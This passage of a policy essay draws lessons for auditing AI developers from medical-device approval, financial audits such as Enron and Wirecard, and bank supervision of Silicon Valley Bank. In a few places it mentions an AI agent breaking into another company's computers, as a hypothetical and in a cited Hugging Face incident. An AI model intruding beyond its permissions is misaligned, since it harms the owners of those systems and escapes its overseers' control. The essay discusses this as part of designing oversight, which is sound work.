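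*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the chain of equivalence through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Each comparison could look reasonable even though the last product differed greatly from the first. In 2016 the FDA began to require full approval, with clinical evidence, for this type of hip, and it later reported that none with this approval were on the American market. The reform removed untested versions, but it came six years after the recall.

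AI developers release new versions far more often than hip manufacturers do, so small differences between versions could add up faster. The exception for "similarly safe or safer" models in the EU's Code of Practice carries this risk. Its drafters should keep the general condition that the reference model has had a full assessment. Without it, a developer could justify the tenth model in a series through a chain of nine comparisons that leads back to a single old test.

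### Approving changes in advance

Reviewing one version of a device is of little use if the manufacturer replaces that version a month later. But if every software update needs a new review, manufacturers may leave a known fault in place to avoid the paperwork. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve a *predetermined change control plan*, which lets the manufacturer make the changes described in the plan without another review. In its final guidance for AI devices two years later, the FDA asked for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks.

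Juniper, a hypothetical company, sells software that detects strokes on brain scans. Its plan allows it to retrain the software on images from new brands of scanner. Each new version must find at least 92 per cent of strokes in a sealed set of 1,000 scans with confirmed strokes, and at least 90 per cent for each scanner brand. It may raise false alarms on no more than 8 per cent of healthy scans.

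Suppose a retrained version detects 950 of the 1,000 strokes but only 84 per cent of the strokes scanned on one brand of scanner. Juniper can't release it, even though it beats the overall target. If Juniper wants the software to detect tumours as well, the plan doesn't apply and the FDA has to review the new use.

There is little evidence on whether such plans make patients safer, because few manufacturers have used them for long. The plans also depend on the manufacturer following the protocol when no reviewer is watching. A later compliance audit could check this fairly easily, because the plan states the tests and pass marks in advance.

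The method suits narrow AI well. Larch could write a similar plan for its face-recognition system, and the EU AI Act already spares developers a new assessment for changes they described in the original one. For a general-purpose model, Birch could at least agree in advance which updates require which tests. If such a plan had required two weeks of biology testing for any update that raised a model's score on a set of laboratory questions by more than two points, Birch's staff couldn't have decided for themselves that an update was too small to matter. But Birch can't list every new ability that retraining might produce, and a plan that covers only the foreseen ones may make people wrongly confident about the rest.

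### Where general-purpose models break the analogy

Product audits work best when the product stays the same, auditors know how it can fail, users report failures, and a test can separate acceptable products from unacceptable ones. These conditions hold to different degrees.

| Condition | Breast implant | Airliner | Juniper's stroke software | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable product | Fixed design and materials | Fixed design, with controlled changes | Changes within an approved plan | Frequent new versions, and customers add tools and instructions |
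| Known failures | Mostly, such as rupture and leaks | A long list from decades of accidents | Mainly missed strokes and false alarms | An open list that grows with the model's abilities |
| Incident data | Useful but slow | Extensive, with flight recorders | Available if hospitals compare results with later diagnoses | Growing, but many failures go unnoticed |
| Testable threshold | Yes, for materials and strength | Yes, though it relies on assumptions | Yes, for error rates | Only for particular tasks |

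The case against the analogy starts with the table's last column. An auditor can't check every use of a general-purpose model for harm. People also attack models deliberately, so last year's test may reveal little about how a model handles a newer attack. For catastrophic risks, developers have no record of past disasters from which to estimate a rate. On this view, a product-style certificate for such a model would be worse than none, because buyers would assume it offered the same assurance as a certificate for a pacemaker.

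This argument is convincing against certifying a general-purpose model as safe in all uses, but much less so against auditing its developer. Immature silicone science was not the reason TÜV Rheinland missed PIP's fraud, and the FAA's certification engineers could have understood a stronger MCAS if someone had told them about it. An auditor could have found both problems by comparing existing records. The same kind of audit would find Birch's three-day biology test, regardless of what the model could do.

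Incident reporting can also work for AI, but only if officials act on the reports. After the first 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the FAA estimated that the fleet could have 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed. The agency warned pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. The second crash came less than five months after the first. An authority that receives a report of an AI agent breaking into another company's computers needs the power to halt similar work during the investigation, and a rule for when to use that power.

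An audit's scope also has to include the danger that matters. Faveri and Auld recall that TÜV India had audited a facility in Rana Plaza, the building in Bangladesh whose collapse in 2013 killed 1,134 workers. The code of conduct used for the audit didn't cover the building's structure. An AI auditor who checks only the tests in a developer's plan could miss a serious danger in the same way. Auditors should have the right to report a serious danger they notice outside the agreed criteria, even if they can't say how likely it is.

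## Lessons from financial audit and bank supervision

Finance has two long-established ways of checking whole organisations, and writers on AI often treat them as one. Private accountants audit companies' yearly accounts and publish an opinion on them, while public supervisors examine banks throughout the year and keep most of their findings secret.

A company can pass an audit of its accounts without being financially sound. On 24 February 2023 the accountancy firm KPMG gave a clean opinion on the accounts of the group that owned Silicon Valley Bank, and the bank failed 14 days later. The accounts followed the rules, which let a bank value bonds it intends to keep at roughly what it paid for them. A note disclosed that the bonds' market value was about $15 billion lower, almost as much as the group's entire equity. KPMG's job was to check that the figures were fair. The bank's supervisors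 were responsible for judging whether it could survive such a loss, much as an adequacy assessor judges whether a safety plan is good enough.

| | Audit of company accounts | Bank supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | A private firm that the company pays | Public officials |
| Question | Do the accounts give a fair picture? | Is the bank sound, and does it obey the law? |
| Criterion | Detailed accounting standards | Laws and minimum ratios, plus officials' judgement |
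| Result | A published opinion | Confidential ratings and findings |
| After a bad result | Investors react, and the company may have to correct its accounts | Officials can order changes |

### How an auditor checks the accounts

Maple, a hypothetical furniture chain, reports sales of $400 million and a pre-tax profit of $50 million. Auditors check these figures against accounting standards, which require, for example, that Maple record a sale when the customer gets the sofa, not when she pays a deposit.

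The auditor first decides how large an error would matter to investors. A common rule of thumb for this *materiality* threshold is 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, or $2.5 million here. She can't check every sale, so she treats the $400 million as 400 million separate dollars, picks some at random and checks the invoice behind each. By the rule of three, if all *n* sampled dollars are genuine, she can be 95 per cent confident that at most 3/*n* of the total is false:

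3/*n* × $400,000,000 = $2,500,000, so *n* = 480

She can check fewer dollars if Maple's *internal controls* are good. Suppose its software won't record a sale without a delivery receipt. If she tests that control and it works, she may accept 63 per cent confidence from the sample, because the test gives her other evidence. The 3 in the formula then becomes a 1, and 160 dollars are enough. That sample is far too small if she never tested the control properly.

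A financial auditor gives a clean opinion if the accounts are fair in all material respects, a qualified opinion if there is a problem confined to part of them, and an adverse opinion if the accounts as a whole are misleading. An auditor who can't get enough evidence may decline to give an opinion.

### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Enron, an American energy company, hid debts and losses in partnerships, some of which its finance chief ran. In November 2001 it admitted overstating its profits by a total of nearly $600 million over four years, and it went bankrupt the next month. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for work other than auditing.

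Carl Bass, a technical expert at Andersen, objected to some of Enron's accounting, and the firm took him off Enron matters after Enron complained. In *PCAOB Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at USC SEC Financial Reporting Conference*, Demetrios Logothetis repeats the common criticism that responsibility at Andersen was so dispersed that the right accounting answer didn't reliably prevail even when people knew it. Andersen staff also shredded Enron documents, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost all its staff.

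Before public inspections replaced the practice, American audit firms reviewed one another. A month after Enron's bankruptcy, Andersen announced that its rival Deloitte had examined its quality controls and found them sound. *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality* finds no evidence that these peer reviews could distinguish good auditors from bad, using measures such as how likely clients were to restate their accounts, but finds that the public inspections could. This is a reason for some scepticism about AI auditors reviewing one another.

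Congress responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets audit standards, inspects audit firms and can punish them. The Act made a committee of independent directors, rather than managers, responsible for hiring the auditor, though the company still pays. It bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to audit clients and makes the lead partner hand over the audit after five years. A firm can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked for the firm on that company's audit within the past year. California's legislators dropped a similar waiting period from AB 1405.

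### Wirecard

In 2014 the European Union tightened its audit rules, limiting the consulting that audit firms could do for companies they audited and requiring companies to change audit firms periodically. Germany set up a new audit regulator in 2016. These reforms did not prevent the collapse of Wirecard, a German payments company. In June 2020 Wirecard said that €1.9 billion, about a quarter of its assets, probably didn't exist. Its auditor, EY, had given it clean opinions for about ten years.

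Wirecard said the money was in Asian bank accounts that a trustee controlled. An auditor normally tests such a claim by writing to the bank and getting the answer directly. The Financial Times reported that for three years Wirecard's auditor, EY, didn't do this with a Singapore bank said to hold much of the cash, and relied instead on documents and screenshots from the trustee and Wirecard. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade AI audit evidence by who could have falsified it, and by that test these documents were almost useless as evidence.

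In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 over its audits of Wirecard and barred it for two years from taking on new listed companies, banks or insurers as audit clients. Germany's financial supervisor had done no better. In 2019 it temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against journalists who had questioned the company's accounts.

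Rules on independence couldn't have made up for skipping such a basic test. Likewise, an auditor checking how much computing power Birch used should ask the data centre's operator, if that isn't Birch itself, and not accept a spreadsheet from Birch.

### What inspectors find in auditors' files

The PCAOB inspects the largest audit firms every year and the others at least every three years. Inspectors choose some audits, read parts of each file and ask whether the auditor had enough evidence for her opinion when she signed it. If she didn't, they list the audit in Part I.A of their report. *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Thomson Reuters) and *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) give the share of inspected audits listed there for the Big Four firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC)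 combined.

| Inspection year | Inspected Big Four audits with a Part I.A deficiency |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

A deficiency doesn't mean the accounts were wrong. The inspectors see only the auditor's file and what the company has published, so they often can't tell whether the accounts were right. The PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Deloitte & Touche LLP* (2026) lists three deficient audits out of 64. In one audit, of a consumer goods company, Deloitte hadn't tested any controls over the prices used to record some of the revenue and had taken too small a sample in one business unit. Maple's auditor would have made the same mistake if she had checked 160 dollars without testing the software.

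The rates also don't describe a typical audit. Inspectors chose 48 of the 64 Deloitte audits they reviewed because those audits looked risky, 12 at random, and four for special topics. The PCAOB warns that results aren't necessarily comparable between years.

Even so, the fall to 8 per cent is hard to explain. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone produced it at 1 in 14,000. That calculation assumes the audits were selected at random, which most weren't, but luck still seems an unlikely explanation. Either the firms improved very quickly or the inspectors became more lenient. The post considers leniency more likely, partly because the four reports are dated over a nine-week span, as they might be if some firms had contested their findings, but it acknowledges that this is speculation.

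Results elsewhere don't settle the question. Audit regulators around the world found faults in 35 per cent of inspected audits in 2025, up from 26 per cent in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. But these regulators use different methods and inspect different firms. Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026) reports that PCAOB inspectors still found faults in 66 per cent of the brokerage-firm audits they picked in 2025, so they hadn't become lenient with everyone. The law keeps draft findings secret, so outsiders can't check whether the board removed any. A regulator of AI auditors could avoid this suspicion by publishing how many draft findings it dropped, and why.

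### A regulator under pressure

In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has since removed four of the PCAOB's five board members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB*, and cut its 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent, to $362 million, according to CFO Dive. The board has approved a budget of $350 million for 2027, which the SEC must still clear, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026). Disciplinary actions fell from 51 to 37 in 2025 and fines fell by half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026).

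QC 1000, a new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work, takes effect on 15 December 2026. Its original version required firms that audit more than 100 public companies to have an outsider with independent judgement help oversee quality control. In September the PCAOB (2026) dropped that requirement, partly to reduce costs, and the SEC approved the changes in early November, as Bramwell (2026) reports in *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*.

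Logothetis, who spent four decades as an auditor before he became chairman, wants inspectors to concentrate on each firm's quality-control system and use individual files mainly to corroborate what they learn about it. He argues that a small, non-statistical sample of files is weak evidence of how a whole firm works. His criticism is fair and fits the Andersen case. But by law, criticisms of a firm's quality control stay confidential if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months, so focusing on systems could reduce what the public learns from inspections, though Logothetis says he doesn't intend that.

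### Do inspections improve audits?

Inspections of auditors mostly seem to improve audit quality. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* concludes that the weight of the evidence favours inspections. Some of the best evidence comes from countries whose governments blocked inspections by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Phillip Lamoreaux's *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* compares foreign auditors of US-listed companies and finds higher-quality audits in countries that allowed inspections. Defond and Lennox, in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, find that auditors gave more adverse opinions on clients' internal controls after inspectors reported more faults in audits of those controls.

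Inspections also affect later audits. Research by the accounting scholar Daniel Aobdia, described in Kellogg Insight's *Audit Regulations Meant to Curb Accounting Scandals Are Working, Mostly*, found that a bad result made auditors work longer on other audits by the same office or partner. After a clean result, the quality of the inspected audit fell the following year. A clean result made another inspection less likely, so the auditors could relax. An AI regulator could prevent this by making reinspection equally likely after any result.

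Auditors may also work to satisfy the inspector rather than to get the right answer. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Accuracy of Accounting Estimates?* examines banks' estimates of future loan losses and finds that they became more cautious but less accurate as inspection findings about them increased. This supports the worry that AI auditors would pad their reports with precautionary findings to protect themselves.

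### How supervisors watch a bank

Each of the largest American banks has its own team of examiners, who supervise it throughout the year. Some of them have desks inside the bank. They read internal risk reports, question managers and run targeted examinations of areas such as lending or computer security. Supervisors traditionally rate a bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market changes.

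The bank may not publish these ratings. Secrecy reduces the risk that a bad rating will start a run on the bank, and may make managers more candid. It also makes weak supervision hard for outsiders to see.

Bank examiners can choose a response that fits the fault. They usually begin with a written finding that describes a problem the bank must correct. If the bank doesn't correct it, they can move on to a formal agreement, a binding order, fines and the removal of managers. As a last resort, the authorities can close the bank. Examiners don't have to prove that a disaster is imminent before taking the early steps.

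### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank's parent group tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, as technology companies deposited the money they had raised from investors. The bank put much of it into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

Seven weeks after Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve published a review, led by Michael Barr, then its vice chair for supervision, of how it had supervised the bank. The review attributed the failure first to the bank's managers and directors, but also found that supervisors hadn't understood how vulnerable the bank was as it grew, and hadn't done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times the average for similar banks. It had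 repeatedly exceeded its own limits on interest-rate risk since 2017, yet examiners continued to rate that risk as satisfactory. Supervisors were still preparing an enforcement agreement when the bank failed. Barr partly blamed looser rules after 2018 and a change in policy that made supervisors less assertive.

The Federal Reserve was reviewing its own work, which is a reason for caution, but the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress, also found that supervisors had been too slow to escalate. That failure is directly relevant to California's proposal to station auditors inside AI developers. The examiners had far better access than any AI auditor has today, and they had documented many of the bank's faults. An auditor stationed at Birch might notice the shortened biology test on the first day, but that would make little difference unless an official acted on it.

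### Independent checks on a bank's models

Silicon Valley Bank also misused a model. In April 2022 it calculated that its interest-rate risk exceeded its limits. Managers responded by changing an assumption about how long customers would keep their deposits in the bank, which lowered the reported risk but not the real risk. They had little evidence for the change.

In 2011, American supervisors issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on the statistical models that banks use to price loans, detect fraud or estimate losses. Under the guidance, the people validating a model should generally have no role in building or using it and no stake in whether it passes. SR 11-7 called their work "effective challenge", which required expertise, independence and enough influence to get a model changed.

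Suppose a bank has a model that predicts mortgage defaults. A validator first examines whether the design makes sense, and notices that the data come only from years when house prices rose. She then compares predictions with results and finds that the model predicted 200 defaults among 10,000 borrowers, but 350 defaulted. She also monitors whether the model becomes less accurate as the bank starts lending to different customers. If she has real influence, she can make the bank recalibrate the model or restrict its use, even if the lending department objects.

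On 17 April 2026 the agencies replaced SR 11-7 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) notes that they also withdrew related documents, including a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models. The new text keeps effective challenge and Willow's three kinds of check, but it is weaker in other ways. It applies mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, and it gives more weight to the rigour of a review than to the validators' position in the organisation. Supervisors won't criticise a bank solely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

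The new guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents, which it calls "novel and rapidly evolving". KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) reports that the agencies plan to request information about both. For now, Willow has detailed guidance for its mortgage formula but only a general instruction to choose suitable controls for an AI agent that can move customers' money. The agent should have the more detailed guidance, although the agencies may be right that methods for mortgage formulas wouldn't suit agents.

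Internal validators are still employees. Ghanem and Al-Bander also grade auditors from 0 to 3 by who controls them, and they give a second team in the same chain of command a 1. The audit's overall grade is its lowest grade. In their mathematical model, an internal team that uses a similar AI agent and the provider's logs finds only 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle see. The figure depends on assumptions, such as that the two agents share 90 per cent of their blind spots, so it illustrates the danger but doesn't measure it.

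Audit firms have a similar gap in checking their own software. Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, reviewed the country's six largest firms in 2025. The firms tested automated tools before giving them to staff, but none used performance indicators to monitor the tools' effect on audit quality. QC 1000 should push US firms to do better, since it requires them to guard against tools that fail or that staff misuse, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *SEC Green-Lights New PCAOB Quality Control Standard*. An auditor of AI systems could start by hiding 20 known faults in a set of logs and counting how many her software finds.

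### A report on the regulator's terms

Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, British financial regulators can order an outside investigation of a firm. The regulator writes the questions, and the firm pays. The regulator either appoints the investigator, called a "skilled person", or approves one whom the firm proposes. If the firm hires the skilled person, the contract must allow that person to speak to the regulator directly.

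In 2014 the Financial Conduct Authority used this power to investigate how the Royal Bank of Scotland had treated small businesses in difficulty. The consultancy Promontory spent more than two years on the review and found widespread inappropriate treatment. The regulator published only a summary, but a parliamentary committee released the full report in 2018. The power therefore produces detailed findings, but slowly and without ensuring that the public sees them. Consultancies may also want other work from the banks they review.

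Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale would give a reviewer hired by the firm under a section 166 order 2 out of 3, the same score as an auditor who works entirely on the developer's terms. That seems too harsh, because the scale doesn't account for who sets the questions. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in excluded OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies because METR and OpenAI had agreed on a narrower scope. Under a section 166 order, a regulator could have required the investigation to cover both and still made OpenAI pay for it.

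### What AI regulators could copy

Officials should find it easier to inspect AI auditors than financial auditors. The PCAOB has to sample from thousands of audits, but if six developers each have one audit a year, inspectors can read every file. Licensing would give inspectors a penalty to impose, but they may be reluctant to impose it, as officials have been in finance. In 2005 American prosecutors charged KPMG with conspiracy over illegal tax shelters, but they deferred the prosecution under a settlement and never took the case to trial. Many observers thought they feared losing another big audit firm so soon after Andersen. Inspectors of AI auditors would also need protection from dismissal, because otherwise a government could get favorable results by replacing the board.

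Legislators could copy the section 166 model with few changes, since it needs only a short law and an official who knows what to ask.

Developers could adopt independent validation without waiting for any law. The White House accord already commits each company to having an internal team, but it doesn't specify what happens when the team objects. At Birch, effective challenge would mean that the biologists could hold up a release, and that only a named executive could overrule them, in writing. An outside auditor could then check the record quickly.

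Graded powers could fill the gap in the FRONTIER Act bill between publicity and an emergency order. An official who learned of Birch's shortened test could first order Birch to finish it within 30 days. If Birch missed the deadline, the official could limit the model to existing customers, and then suspend it. Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings are a reason to make each step automatic unless the official explains in writing why not.

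### What AI doesn't have

Maple's auditor can add a $1 million error in sales to a $2 million error in stock and see that the total exceeds her $2.5 million threshold. Birch's auditor has no common unit for faults such as a shortened biology test and a weak password, so she has to judge each one separately. Ten minor faults may together be serious, but she can't calculate whether they are.

A common unit also lets the law require officials to act. Since 1991, American supervisors have had to take set steps as a bank's capital falls through fixed thresholds. These requirements didn't help with Silicon Valley Bank, whose reported capital stayed above the thresholds because accounting rules left out its losses on bonds. AI regulators have no number comparable to a capital ratio, and if they invent one, developers will have the same incentive that banks have to look good on it.

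Outsiders also have records that can be checked against most of a company's own. Maple's bank knows how much cash Maple has, and its suppliers know what it bought. But few outsiders, except perhaps a cloud company, have a record of what Birch's staff did with an unreleased model. Willow's validator also learns every month how many borrowers defaulted, whereas an auditor who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe may never learn whether the estimate was right.

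AI auditing also lacks the long history of financial auditing. Since the 1930s, American law has required companies that sell shares to the public to have their accounts audited, and accountants have argued ever since over what counts as a sale or a loss. Auditors of frontier AI have few answers settled by that kind of debate, so they should publish their reasons for calling a deviation material or immaterial, which later auditors can then dispute.
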